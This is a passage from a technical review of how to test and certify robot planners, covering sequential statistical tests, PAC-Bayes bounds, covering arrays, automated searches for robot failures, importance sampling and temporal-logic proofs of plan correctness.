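A sequential test is a calculation that stays valid however often the tester looks. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, developed one for comparing an old planner with a new one. The tester keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each pair of runs, one by each planner, the tester multiplies the score by

1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)

where r₁ and r₀ are the results of the new and old planners, from 0 for failure to 1 for success. The tester sets ξ between 0 and 1 using only earlier results. With ξ at 0.5, the score grows by half when the new planner succeeds and the old one fails, halves in the opposite case, and stays put when they tie. If the score ever reaches 20, the tester stops and declares the new planner better. Eight wins in a row would be enough.

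This works because the score does not tend to grow if the new planner is no better. In that case, the score behaves like a gambler's money in a game that doesn't favor the gambler. Someone who starts such a game with one dollar has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, whatever their betting strategy.

A tester can give partial credit for a half-finished task, such as 0.5 for completing three of six stages. Snyder and colleagues applied this to Toyota's data from ten comparisons on multi-step tasks, which had used 500 real runs and 2,000 simulated ones. The best sequential test based only on success or failure would have needed 376 real runs and 1,280 simulated ones. The new test, using partial credit, would have needed 286 and 598, which is 43% and 70% fewer than were originally used. On one real task, cutting an apple into slices, success counts never distinguished the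 two models, but partial credit did after 29 runs of each. Neither scoring method distinguished the models on another real task, installing a bicycle's brake rotor.

These savings apply to comparisons, but the same method can also certify a single planner. To show that its success rate exceeds 90%, the tester multiplies the score by 1 + λ(r − 0.9) after each run. At the largest permitted λ, a success multiplies the score by 1.11 and any failure reduces it to zero. Reaching 20 then takes 29 straight successes, as in the flawless-streak test. If λ is 0.5, it takes 62 straight successes, but a failure does not end the test and adds only about 12 to the number of successes needed.

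Partial credit is riskier in a certificate than in a comparison because the certificate then describes average progress instead of the success rate. A robot that completes nine of ten stages and always fails the last one makes 90% progress but never completes the task. Sequential tests also need independent draws from the task distribution, which Snyder and colleagues treat as a necessary assumption and recommend checking.

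### Bounds from training data

Testers normally need tasks that were not used in training, because a planner may do well on its training tasks for reasons that don't carry over to new ones. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") avoid the need for separate tasks by using the planner's record on its training tasks and adding a penalty for how much the training data shaped it.

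The method works with a range of candidate planners. Before seeing the training tasks, the designer assigns each candidate a probability, and together these form the prior, P₀. Training then shifts probability towards the candidates that do well, which gives a new distribution, P. When the robot goes to work, it draws one candidate from P. Gurgen, Majumdar and Veer (2021), in *Learning Provably Robust Motion Planners Using Funnel Libraries*, use this version of the bound:

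C ≤ (√(Ĉ + R) + √R)²

R = [KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N / δ)] / 2N

Ĉ is the average cost over N training environments, and C is the expected cost in new environments from the same source. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far P has moved from the prior P₀. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training environments. The penalty R shrinks with more environments and grows as P moves further from P₀.

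Gurgen and colleagues tried this on a simulated car overtaking slower traffic and a simulated drone flying between obstacles. The car's planner, a small neural network, repeatedly chose whether to move left, keep lane or move right. For each manoeuvre, the team calculated a "funnel", a region that the vehicle is guaranteed not to leave despite disturbances up to a stated size. They arranged the funnels so that each manoeuvre ends where any other can safely begin. They counted a collision whenever any part of a funnel touched an obstacle, so the bound would cover disturbances even if the training runs omitted them.

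They drew 40 candidate planners from a prior they had trained on separate environments. With 40 equally likely candidates, KL can't exceed ln 40, or about 3.7. At N = 4,000 and δ = 0.01, R is then at most 0.0016, and a training cost of 13% would give a bound of 16.3%. With 100 environments, the same training cost would give a bound of about 45%. The car's bound was 16.23%, and its cost in new simulations with disturbances was 14.44%. The drone's bound was 19.7%, and its measured cost was 19.0%. When they trained the car's planner without funnels, disturbances raised its cost to 17.38%, above its bound of 16.66%.

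The bounds are tight, but they apply to average progress through a run, which is a weaker measure than the success rate. The cost of a run is the share of its manoeuvres that the vehicle fails to complete before a collision. Gurgen and colleagues describe the car's result as successful navigation of at least 83.77% of new environments, but the formula guarantees only that the car completes that share of its manoeuvres on average. A car that crashed on the last of ten manoeuvres in every run would never succeed, yet its cost would be 10%, within the 16.23% limit. Scoring each run 0 for success and 1 for failure would bound the success rate, but it would also change the figures.

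Extending the method to large planners is difficult. To keep R below 0.01 with 4,000 environments, KL must stay below about 71 (roughly 100 bits). Even then, a training cost of 10% would only guarantee a cost of at most 18.6%. Training a network with billions of parameters can easily push KL far above 71. Work on language models has run into the same obstacle. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gets tight bounds only by restricting the changes made in training to very few parameters.

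*Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) cites five papers from 2021 to 2023 that use such bounds to train or certify robot controllers, and stresses that a meaningful guarantee depends on how the data arose. *PAC-DP* (2026) applies the idea to diffusion policies, a common type of network for robot arms, and reports higher success rates on a real arm, especially when demonstrations were scarce. However, its bound covers the training loss, which measures how well the network imitates demonstrations, and a low loss does not guarantee that the robot will finish the task. The basic bounds also require independent data and losses within a fixed range. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that typical reinforcement learning, in which robots learn by trial and error, violates both assumptions. For a large planner that follows language, fresh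 tests remain the more practical way to bound the success rate.

### What high reliability costs

At five minutes a run, 299 runs take about 25 hours of robot time and 2,995 take ten days. Claiming a 99.99% success rate requires 29,956 runs without a failure, or 104 days. These times exclude resets and setting up a different task for each run, and each new version of the model must be tested again. If all 1,800 real runs in the Toyota study had been successful attempts by one planner at randomly drawn tasks, they would have supported a claim of 99.8%. In a home that gives ten instructions a day, that rate still allows a failure about every 60 days.

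The number of test runs needed depends on the reliability someone wants to claim, not on the number of skills or the length of the instructions. The 312.5 million possible five-step sequences of a robot with 50 skills therefore don't by themselves make sampling impractical. Many jobs don't need 99.99% reliability. A robot that folds towels may be worth buying at 90%, which takes 29 flawless runs to establish, or 46 with one failure. Tests can also run in parallel. Twenty robots would complete 2,995 five-minute runs in half a day, not counting resets. Sequential tests reduce unnecessary runs, and methods such as the one in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) use simulated runs to tighten a bound from a small number of real ones.

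This reply is convincing for moderate claims about the average success rate, if the tasks people later give the robot resemble those in the sample. It is much weaker where one rare failure could do serious harm. If a robot receives a particular instruction once in every 10,000 on average, there is a 74% chance that a sample of 2,995 will not include it, so a tester who worries about such instructions has to search for them deliberately.

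## Searching task combinations for failures

In random testing, most runs cover cases the robot handles well. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives the example of a controller for the Go2 walking robot that fails about 3.6 times in 10,000 runs. A tester would need about 2,800 random runs to see one failure and 280,000 to see 100. To find such failures in fewer runs, testers can cover task combinations systematically or use each result to guide the next test towards the worst cases.

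### Covering every pair of skills

Suppose an instruction has three slots, each holding any of ten skills numbered 0 to 9. This gives 1,000 possible sequences. A tester can pick 100 of them by taking every combination of first and second skill and using the last digit of their sum as the third. For example, the set includes 3, 8, 1 because 3 + 8 = 11.

The third skills form a Latin square, a ten-by-ten grid in which each digit appears once in every row and column, so every possible pair of skills in any two slots appears in exactly one test. If pouring in the first slot always ruins carrying in the third, one of the 100 tests will reveal it. A hundred random sequences would cover only about 63% of the 300 pairs, and it would take about 870 to have a 95% chance of covering them all.

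Such a set is called a covering array. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) defines it as a minimal set of tests that contains every combination of values for any t factors, where t is the array's strength. The Latin square has strength 2. For a robot with 50 skills and five slots, 2,500 of the 312.5 million possible sequences can cover every pair. At five minutes per test, that takes under nine days. Covering every combination of three takes at least 125,000 tests, or 434 days.

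According to the same work, testing combinations of two to four inputs is enough to find more than 90% of failures in ordinary software. It's less clear that this holds for a learned planner, because a neural network responds to the whole image and instruction at once.

### What pair coverage misses

Some failures occur only when three skills are combined. A counter may have room for any two objects but not for a third, so the last placement fails only after two others. If only one of the 1,000 sequences fails, the Latin square has a 10% chance of containing it. Each pair also gets only one run, so a pair that fails 30% of the time has a 70% chance of passing.

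Differences in physical state are harder to cover. "Pick up the cup" is one value in the array, whether the handle faces the robot or the wall. Testers can add the cup's position as a factor, but *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) notes that they must first divide continuous factors into a finite set of values. The robot may still fail at a position between two tested ones.

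"Full pair coverage" can also mean very different amounts of testing, depending on how testers define the factors. *M³-Test* (2026) makes this point about testing models that answer questions about images. Suppose there are five kinds of image change and five kinds of text change, each at four levels of severity. If each combination of kind and severity is one value, there are two factors with 20 values each, and covering every pair takes 400 tests. If kind and severity are separate factors, 25 tests are enough, but they leave out 375 of those 400 pairs.

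Developers can also use covering arrays to choose training data, as *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) does for robot instructions. They can then no longer use the sequences chosen for training to test the planner on new combinations.

### Steering tests towards failure

An automated search generates an instruction or scene, runs the planner, scores the outcome and uses the score to choose the next test. If a kitchen robot picks the wrong bowl when two are present, the search might add more bowls or put them closer together. Most searches use simulators, because they need hundreds or thousands of runs and failures on a real robot can cause damage. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) avoids risky runs by using data from a robot's runs in normal conditions to predict how it will perform in changed ones, though these predictions still need confirmation.

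Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *VLATest*, generated tests without steering. Their program places objects at random and can vary ten features of a scene, including the target object, the lighting and the camera's position. They created 18,604 scenes and tested seven VLA models on them in 78,604 simulated runs. In 1,000 scenes per task, the models on average picked up an object in 12.8% of runs and put one object inside another in 0.5%. The team then repeated 1,434 successful runs under changed conditions. The models still succeeded in 61.3% of them when the lighting changed, and in 34.0% when the camera moved by up to 5 centimetres and turned by up to 5 degrees.

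Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, searched for difficult wordings instead. They gave GPT-4o a picture of the scene and a short task label, and asked it for instructions a user might give. They then ran the robot on each instruction and added the failures to the next prompt as examples. In the CALVIN benchmark, they generated 270 instructions for 27 tasks in each round. A model that succeeded about 90% of the time on the benchmark's own instructions succeeded 53% of the time on the generated ones. One of the worst instructions was "Check for obstructions, then apply force to close the drawer snugly", with a success rate of 1.05%, although the robot could close the drawer when told to do so more simply.

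Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *FATE-VLA*, added a program that learns where failures are likely. The search begins with scenes as different from one another as possible. Once it has seen both a success and a failure, it trains a random forest, a prediction model made of many decision trees, to predict the outcome from the object, its position and its orientation. In one version, the search gives each candidate scene the score

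α × predicted chance of failure + (1 − α) × distance from earlier tests

and runs the candidate with the highest score. The weight α rises to 0.85 during the search, so early tests explore and later ones concentrate on likely failures. The team ran each search ten times, with 200 tests each time. For NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, random tests failed 35.6% of the time and tests chosen only for variety failed 36.5% of the time. The best search using predictions reached 65.3%, so the improvement came from learning where the model fails.

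A search that looks only for the highest failure rate can keep finding the same weakness. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counters this by sorting scenes by the activity they produce inside the model. Its search method rewards finding either a harder scene of a familiar kind or a difficult scene of a new kind. It varies 25 numbers that describe object positions, camera, light and colours, and runs each scene four times, for up to 3,200 runs. *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation for Robust Robot Policies* (Srikanth, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of search to the wording of instructions.

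| Study | Model | What the tests vary | Failures on comparison tests | Failures on generated tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnik and colleagues | OpenVLA | Wording | 24.0% | 69.2% |
| Kanwal and colleagues | GR00T N1.6 | Object, position, orientation | 35.6% | 65.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues | π0.5 | 25 features of the scene | 1.6% | 62.0% |

Kanwal and colleagues compare against random scenes, and the other two compare against the benchmark's standard tests. The OpenVLA result comes from five sets of 100 generated tests with no rounds of refinement, so it reflects the effect of the new wording but not of the steering.

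The figures in the last column depend on which tests were run, so they don't estimate how often these models would fail in use. Kanwal and colleagues describe GR00T's success rate as dropping from 64.4% to 34.7%, but only the mix of tests changed, not the model. Even a very high failure rate may be weak evidence that the search is effective. *VLAMotor* (2026) reports failures in 1,108 of 1,200 generated tests, with a failure rate of about 90% for OpenVLA, but OpenVLA also failed 95.3% of the random tests in Kanwal and colleagues' study.

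The three studies in the table show that automated search can find scenes and wording that cause failures. All three used short tasks, and none searched over different orders of several skills. Automated search is promising for composed instructions but less proven, since each run takes longer and there are far more combinations to search.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

A search will find scoring mistakes as readily as the robot's mistakes. Karnik and colleagues' list of the hardest instructions puts "Start by identifying the drawer and open it fully" under the task of pushing something into the drawer, but their discussion assigns it to opening the drawer. If the list is right, a robot that followed the instruction exactly would have been counted as failing.

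Impossible tests cause a similar problem. Zhao and colleagues' search gives no credit for a scene in which all four runs fail, partly to favor scenes the model can sometimes handle. This rule also hides some of the worst real failures, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time in a scene has a 66% chance of failing all four runs.

Writing a separate success check for every generated instruction is slow. In *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots*, Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026) compare pairs of runs instead. If the instruction is to pick up an apple, replacing "pick" with "grab" should leave the robot's path nearly unchanged, and moving the apple should change the path by a related amount. They tested five vision-language-action models on 9,320 such pairs and detected several kinds of failure, including some that a check of the final state would miss. Instructions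 that combine tasks would need looser rules, because a robot may validly do two tasks in a different order on the second run.

### What a search can prove

One confirmed failure refutes a certificate that the robot always completes every instruction built from its skills. Refuting a claim of at least 90% success on every instruction takes slightly more work, because that claim allows occasional failures. If a tester runs 800 instructions four times each, and the true success rate is exactly 90% on all of them, about 42 instructions will still fail at least twice by chance. The tester should therefore pick one suspicious instruction and run it twice more. Two failures in those new runs would be good evidence against the claim, since they would happen at most 1% of the time if it were true.

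Finding no failures proves much less than finding one. If 10,000 random draws from real use all succeed, the failure rate is below about 0.03% at 95% confidence. The same number of tests chosen by a search gives no such bound, because the search may have tried only crowded counters while the robot fails whenever the fridge is nearly empty. Karnik and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss some kinds of failure. If every test in a covering array succeeds, that shows only that the robot succeeded at least once with each pair in the conditions tested.

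### From a search to a failure rate

Importance sampling can turn a directed search into an estimate of the failure rate in real use. The tester draws tests from a distribution q that favors likely failures, then gives each failure a weight to correct for this. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes the method. With N tests, the estimate is

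(1/N) × Σ wᵢfᵢ, where wᵢ = p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here fᵢ is 1 if test xᵢ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and p(xᵢ) is the probability of that test in real use.

Suppose 1% of a household's instructions involve two similar bowls. The robot fails 20% of these and no others, so its true failure rate is 0.2%. Before each run, the tester tosses a coin to decide whether to draw a two-bowl instruction or some other one. Each two-bowl failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. In 1,000 runs there will be about 100 of these failures. Their weights add up to about 2, and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimate of about 0.2%. This estimate is about as precise as one from 55,000 random runs.

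The method works much less well if the robot also fails one in 1,000 of the other instructions. Each of those failures has a weight of 1.98, as much as 99 two-bowl failures, so a single one changes the estimate a lot. The same 1,000 runs are then only as informative as about 1,500 random runs.

The estimate would be even worse if the tester drew instructions from outside the two-bowl group only 1% of the time. About 99% of such tests would contain no failures from outside that group, and their estimated failure rate would be about 0.2% with a narrow margin of error, when the true rate is 0.3%. Importance sampling is unreliable when the search rarely tests cases that are common in use and sometimes fail, and the results may show no sign of the error.

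Mixing in ordinary tests, drawn from the real task distribution, limits the damage. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) does this to obtain a high-confidence bound. If at least half the tests are ordinary, no weight can exceed 2. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) uses a learned failure predictor to choose q, with an adjustable setting that reduces the harm from wrong predictions. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) identifies choosing q well as the main difficulty.

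Long tasks make the problem worse if the search alters every step, because the weights multiply. Suppose an object is out of place at each step with probability one third, and the search raises this to two thirds. A step with a misplaced object has a weight of ½, and any other step has a weight of 2. Over ten steps, the weight of a run can range from 1/1,024 to 1,024. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) note in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* that earlier adaptive methods scaled poorly to long sequences. They developed two new ones that adjust the search according to the current state.

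The tester also has to know p. If two-bowl instructions make up 3% of real use instead of 1%, the 0.2% estimate should have been about 0.6%.

### Whether rare failures matter

People who favor random sampling can object that a search with 25 features to adjust will nearly always find a failure, and that such failures may be too rare to matter. Fixing a failure caused by a strange combination of camera angle and table color may help users less than fixing a towel-folding skill that fails one time in ten.

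Karnik and colleagues reply that some of the failures they found involve ordinary requests, such as "Pick up the blue cube from the surface". Users also can't avoid the unusual requests that cause failures, because they can't tell in advance which wordings will fail. If 100,000 robots each receive ten instructions a day, even a one-in-a-million instruction comes up about once a day. A daily failure may be tolerable if the robot drops a towel, but not if it leaves a pan on the heat.

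The reply is strong for serious harms and common wordings, but the objection has force for milder failures, because repairs can worsen performance on other tasks. Zhao and colleagues trained π0.5 further on its own successes in difficult scenes. Its success rate rose from 38.0% to 81.8% on held-out scenes from their search, but fell from 98.4% to 95.6% on the benchmark's standard tasks. If real use were a mix of these two kinds of scene, the repair would lower the average success rate if fewer than about 6% of the scenes were difficult.

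## Proving plans correct against a formal task

A search that finds no failures gives little evidence about the sequences it skipped, and no tester can run all 312.5 million five-step sequences. People who favor proofs argue that testing every sequence is unnecessary. A planner builds every sequence from the same few skills using the same few rules, so a proof about those skills and rules also covers untested sequences. Such a proof needs an exact statement of the task and a description of what each skill does.

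### The soup instruction in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about order and time. Its smallest units are facts that are true or false at each moment. For the soup task these could be "hot" (the soup is hot and in the plastic bowl), "served" (the bowl of soup is on the table) and "open" (the fridge door is open). The signs ¬, ∧, ∨ and → stand for "not", "and", "or" and "if … then". Four operators deal with time:

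- X a means that a is true at the next moment.
- F a means that a is true now or at some later moment.
- G a means that a is true now and at every later moment.
- a U b means that b becomes true at some moment, and a is true until then.

If each skill takes one moment, the soup instruction becomes

F (hot ∧ F (served ∧ ¬open)) ∧ G (open → (X ¬open ∨ X X ¬open))

The first half requires that the soup is hot in the right bowl at some moment and that, at that moment or later, it is on the table with the fridge shut. The second half requires that whenever the door is open, it is shut one or two moments later. Whoever wrote the formula guessed the limit of two moments. The formula also allows the robot to serve the soup cold, take it away, heat it and bring it back. Adding "¬served U hot" would rule this out.

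The second half is a safety property, which means that every violation happens at a definite moment, in this case the third moment in a row with the door open. The first half is co-safe, which means that a finite run can fulfil it. No finite run can violate it for good, because the robot could still heat the soup later.

### An automaton that tracks progress

Standard software can translate a formula like this into a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads the facts at each moment and moves from one state to another. The soup automaton needs eight states. Six of them record whether the soup has been hot yet and whether the door has been open for zero, one or two moments. The other two are "finished" and "failed". Two plans show how it works:

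| Moment | Plan A | State after the step | Plan B | State after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the fridge | Not hot, door open for one moment | Open the fridge | Not hot, door open for one moment |
| 2 | Put the soup on the counter | Not hot, door open for two moments | Put the soup on the counter | Not hot, door open for two moments |
| 3 | Shut the fridge | Not hot, door shut | Heat the soup in the plastic bowl | Failed |
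| 4 | Heat the soup in the plastic bowl | Hot, door shut | | |
| 5 | Carry the bowl to the table | Finished | | |

A symbolic planner combines the automaton with a model of the kitchen, which lists what each skill requires and what it changes. After the second moment, the robot could either heat the soup or shut the fridge. Heating the soup would lead to "failed", so the planner rejects Plan B and selects shutting the fridge.

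The soup is in the fridge, on the counter, hot in the bowl or on the table, and the door is open or shut, which makes eight kitchen situations and at most 64 pairs of a situation and an automaton state. With five skills, the planner has to check at most 320 moves, and these cover plans of any length. A robot with 50 skills and 1,000 such pairs has 50,000 moves to check, however many sequences those moves could form. But the number of situations can grow quickly, since 20 independent yes-or-no facts produce about a million.

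This suits planners that name their steps, since a VLA model gives the checker no plan to inspect.

### Contracts between skills

The proof so far doesn't show that the robot can physically carry out the plan. To address this, an engineer can attach a contract to each skill. The contract guarantees that the skill, if started in any of a set of entry states, will reach one of a set of exit states within a time limit, with at least a stated probability. Two skills can be chained if every exit state of the first is an entry state of the second. Suppose the fetching skill leaves the soup carton anywhere within 50 centimetres of the robot, but the pouring skill works only within 30. These skills can't be chained, so the engineer has to make the first more precise, extend the range of the second, or add a skill that slides the carton closer.

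If three skills fit together and each has a 98% contract, the sequence succeeds at least 94.1% of the time (0.98³). This bound does not require failures to be independent. Each contract holds from every entry state, so once the first skill succeeds, the second has at least a 98% chance of success wherever the first left the carton. The chain rule multiplies these conditional success rates to give the bound.

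Contracts also let the same number of tests cover many more plans. Suppose a robot has 50 skills whose contracts allow them to run in any order, and testers run each skill 299 times without a failure. By the formula for tests with no failures, the testers can claim with 95% confidence that the product of the 50 success rates is at least 99%. Every sequence that uses each skill at most once then has a success rate of at least 99%, with the same confidence. About 254 million of these sequences have five steps. At a minute each, the 14,950 runs would take about ten days. Running 299 randomly chosen whole tasks would support only a claim about the average success rate across tasks.

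Few robots would pass, since even skills that succeed 99.9% of the time would almost certainly fail at least once in 14,950 runs. The calculation also assumes that a skill succeeds equally often from all its entry states. Suppose pouring always fails when the carton is in one corner, which makes up 1% of the entry set. Tests from random starts will give a success rate of about 99%, but if the fetching skill always puts the carton in that corner, the sequence will never succeed.

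### Labyrinths made of familiar rooms

Neary, Samyal and colleagues built a training method around contracts in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (2023). In their main test, a simulated agent had to cross a labyrinth and reach the goal at least 95% of the time without touching lava. It had 12 skills, each a neural network that learned by trial and error to cross one room. The designers supplied each skill's entry and exit states.

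In a high-level model, each skill is a single move that either succeeds with a fixed probability or ends the task in failure. Neary and colleagues proved that if each skill achieves its stated probability from every entry state, the real system reaches the goal at least as often as the model predicts. Each skill's exit set must lie entirely inside another skill's entry set or not overlap it, so that completing a skill always determines which skills can start next.

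The method also works backwards from the 95% target. It calculates the success rate each skill needs, trains a skill that falls short, and recalculates. In one version of the labyrinth, each move had a 10% chance of going wrong. The program first chose a short route past the lava, which required 97% success in one room. After 500,000 training steps, the skill for that room had reached only 88%. The program then switched to a longer route with five skills at 99% each, giving an overall success rate of 95.1%.

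The most relevant test of new combinations used four labyrinths built from the same six rooms. The agent learned three skills in the first labyrinth, one more in the second and two more in the third. It needed no new skills for the fourth, and before it took a step there, the model predicted that it would meet the 95% requirement.

The theorem holds, but Neary and colleagues only estimated the success rates it needs. In the grid version of the labyrinth, they ran each skill 300 times from randomly chosen entry states. This measures the average success rate over entry states, whereas the theorem requires the lowest. In another version, the agent rolled a ball through the rooms, so each entry set contained infinitely many positions and speeds. They call their estimates for that version rough. Even so, the model's predictions closely matched the success rates they measured in the grid version.

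They also assume that some mechanism ends each skill as soon as it reaches an exit state, but real robots may not have one that works that well. If errors were independent, a planner with the 91.3% accuracy that Innovation Post reports for Gemini Robotics ER 2 would get five handoffs in a row right only about 63% of the time.

### Rooms with moving opponents

Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2025) tried to guarantee the learned part as well, in *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*. Their planner has a map of the rooms but no information about how things move inside them. For each exit direction, the agent learns a policy for leaving a room safely, together with a small model of the room that a computer can analyse exactly. The planner uses these models to choose a route. It has to keep track of which door the agent came in by, because the same exit may be safe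 from one door and dangerous from another.

The guarantee depends on how well the small model predicts what happens next. Let L be its average prediction error, from 0 to 1, and n the average length of a training run in moves. Then

|predicted value − true value| ≤ L × n / (1 − γ)

The "value" is a success rate in which later successes count for less. At γ = 0.99, a success after 100 moves counts 0.37 times as much as an immediate one. This discounting lets the planner multiply the values of successive rooms. Nobody can measure L exactly, but about 15,000 observed moves are enough to put an upper limit on it with 95% confidence, which is what "probably approximately correct" means here.

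Another theorem extends the guarantee from single rooms to the whole route. It requires that training in each room cover all the states the agent will encounter there on the route. It also adds a penalty for errors in the model's estimate of the state in which the agent enters a room.

Delgrange and colleagues tested the method in a grid world and in the video game Doom, with opponents that moved between rooms. They trained four policies, one for each direction, and reused them without further training as they added rooms or opponents.

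| Test | Opponents | Runs that reached the goal | Predicted value | Measured value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doom, 8 rooms | 8 | 89% | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| Doom, 8 rooms | 20 | 39% | 0.087 | 0.069 |
| Grid, 9 rooms, 3 lives | 11 | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid, 25 rooms, 5 lives | 23 | 57% | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| Grid, 49 rooms, 7 lives | 47 | 3% | 0.004 | 0.000006 |

The predictions for Doom were good, but in the second grid-world test shown here the predicted value was more than 40 times the measured one. A certificate that predicts too high a value is dangerous. Delgrange and colleagues call the grid-world predictions consistent with the results because they lie between the measured value and the plain success rate. Opponents that wander between rooms may explain part of the error, since the theory treats each room as a separate process.

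The formal bound doesn't help with these agents. The reported limits on L range from 0.32 to 0.78. With γ at 0.99, even the lowest gives a bound of at least 32 on the difference between two numbers between 0 and 1. The bound is this large partly because the method for estimating L counts randomness in the room as error, so even a perfect model of a coin toss would score 0.5. The theorem shows that better models give better guarantees, but the evidence for these agents comes from the test runs.

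Delgrange and colleagues compare their method with an earlier one, CLAPS (2023). CLAPS calculates a number from the current state that tends not to rise as the agent moves, and uses it to derive a guarantee of reaching the goal and avoiding danger. It requires the probability that each move leads to each state to be known in advance, while Delgrange and colleagues' method requires only a simulator.

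### Tasks revealed after training

*Neurosymbolic Motion and Task Planning for Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (Sun and Shoukry, 2024) gives a bound on how often a robot will satisfy an LTL formula, even though the robot receives the formula, the layout of obstacles and its starting position only after its networks are trained.

The method divides the robot's possible states, such as its position and heading, into small cells, and the possible ways of steering into small groups of similar controllers. It trains a small neural network for each pairing of a cell with a group. After each training step, it adjusts the weights of the network's last layer to guarantee that the network behaves like a controller from its group within its cell. This constraint makes the network behave like a known move from one cell towards others, even though the network itself can be hard to interpret.

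When the task arrives, the program calculates how likely each move is to lead to each cell. These cells and probabilities form the symbolic model. The program then pairs this model with the automaton for the formula, as in the soup example, and works backwards from the time limit. For each pair it picks the network that gives the best chance of finishing:

V(k, cell, state) = max over networks of Σ P(next cell) × V(k + 1, next cell, next state)

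V is the greatest probability of finishing from that point on, and k is the number of moves so far. V is 1 if the automaton has reached "finished", and 0 if time runs out first.

The automaton also provides the kind of memory that LADDER's spoon task requires. Sun and Shoukry point out that a single network that responds only to the robot's current state generally can't learn to satisfy temporal formulas. Their planner chooses a network based on both the robot's cell and the automaton's state, so the robot can act differently the second time it visits the same place.

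Their main theorem limits the gap between the planner's prediction and reality:

|P(robot satisfies the formula) − predicted probability| ≤ H × Z × Δ

H is the number of time steps allowed and Z is the number of automaton states. Δ depends on the size of the cells and controller groups, and on how sharply the robot's motion changes with its state and commands. The designer can make Δ as small as they like by using smaller cells and groups. For a task with 20 steps and the eight-state soup automaton, Δ must be below about 0.0003 to keep the error within five percentage points.

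This precision takes more computation as robots become more complex. Sun and Shoukry's simulated robot had three state variables, two for position and one for heading. A robot arm with seven joints has 14, if each joint has a position and a speed. Dividing each variable into ten intervals would give 100 trillion cells. The symbolic model has to represent these cells, although the program doesn't have to train a network for every pairing. When a new task needs a network that hasn't been trained, the program can briefly adjust the nearest existing one.

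Sun and Shoukry trained networks in simulation for one arrangement of obstacles, then tested them on five new ones. The plotted paths reached the goal and avoided the obstacles in all six. The researchers also tried the method on a real robotic vehicle. The tasks were new, but the robot's dynamics were mostly known in advance. Training used an approximate model of its motion, and the program received an estimate of that model's error along with the task.

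### Joining verified plans

Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, check plans that a language model writes as short computer programs. Their software converts each program into an automaton, and a model checker tests whether the automaton obeys a safety rule for every possible sequence of sensor readings.

In one example, GPT-4o-mini wrote two programs to make an outdoor robot turn right at an intersection. The rule was that the robot must not send a driving command immediately after its sensor reports a pedestrian:

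G (pedestrian → X ¬drive)

One program stopped for a pedestrian and then drove on without looking again. The checker rejected it because a second pedestrian could arrive during the stop, but it passed the other program. In another example, an indoor robot had to ask someone for a backpack, but only when both a person and the backpack were in the room. One program failed because the first person might refuse and leave with the backpack, and the robot would then ask the next person without checking that the backpack was still there. A tester could easily miss a case like this.

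Checking a long plan takes more computation than checking its parts, so Yang and colleagues state a theorem that safe plans can be joined. If each of two plans obeys a safety rule by itself, and the step between them can't break the rule, the combined plan obeys it too. This is because any violation must happen at a definite moment, either in the first plan, in the step between them or in the second plan.

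No such argument can prove that the robot finishes the task, because the theorem holds for plans in any order, and finishing can depend on the order. A plan for heating soup and a plan for serving it could each obey every safety rule, but if the robot ran them in the wrong order, it would serve the soup cold.

The theorem is too broad even for safety. In the example of the raw chicken and the lettuce, neither plan alone breaks the rule against using the same board for both. Suppose the chicken plan ends by putting down the knife and the lettuce plan begins by fetching the lettuce. Nothing goes wrong where the two plans join, but the combined plan breaks the rule soon afterward, when the lettuce goes on the chicken's board. The mistake in the proof is to treat the second plan as if nothing had happened before it.

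The rules that Yang and colleagues tested avoid this problem because each concerns only a single moment or two successive ones, so checking the junction is enough. For rules that depend on events further back, the checker can carry the automaton's state across the junction and test the second plan from that state. The handoff then includes facts such as "the board has touched raw chicken", as in a contract.

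The team also used the checker to improve the language model. They trained it further on 100 driving plans that had passed, and nearly all the plans it then wrote for new driving tasks obeyed the rules. This reduces the number of failed attempts, but each plan must still be checked to guarantee that it obeys the rules.

### The assumptions behind the proofs

The proofs rely on quite different assumptions about how the robot moves, what it can perceive and what its skills do.

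| Proof | Dynamics | Perception | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neary and colleagues | Behave in use as they did in the test runs | The system detects when a skill has reached its exit set | Each achieves its stated success rate from every entry state |
| Delgrange and colleagues | The map is correct and the simulator is accurate | The small model never confuses goal or danger states with others | Training covers every state that the route will produce |
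| Sun and Shoukry | An approximate model is available, with a good estimate of its error | The robot knows its exact state | Each network stays within its controller group, which training enforces |
| Yang and colleagues | None, because the proof covers only the program | Sensor functions report the truth | Each command does what its name promises |

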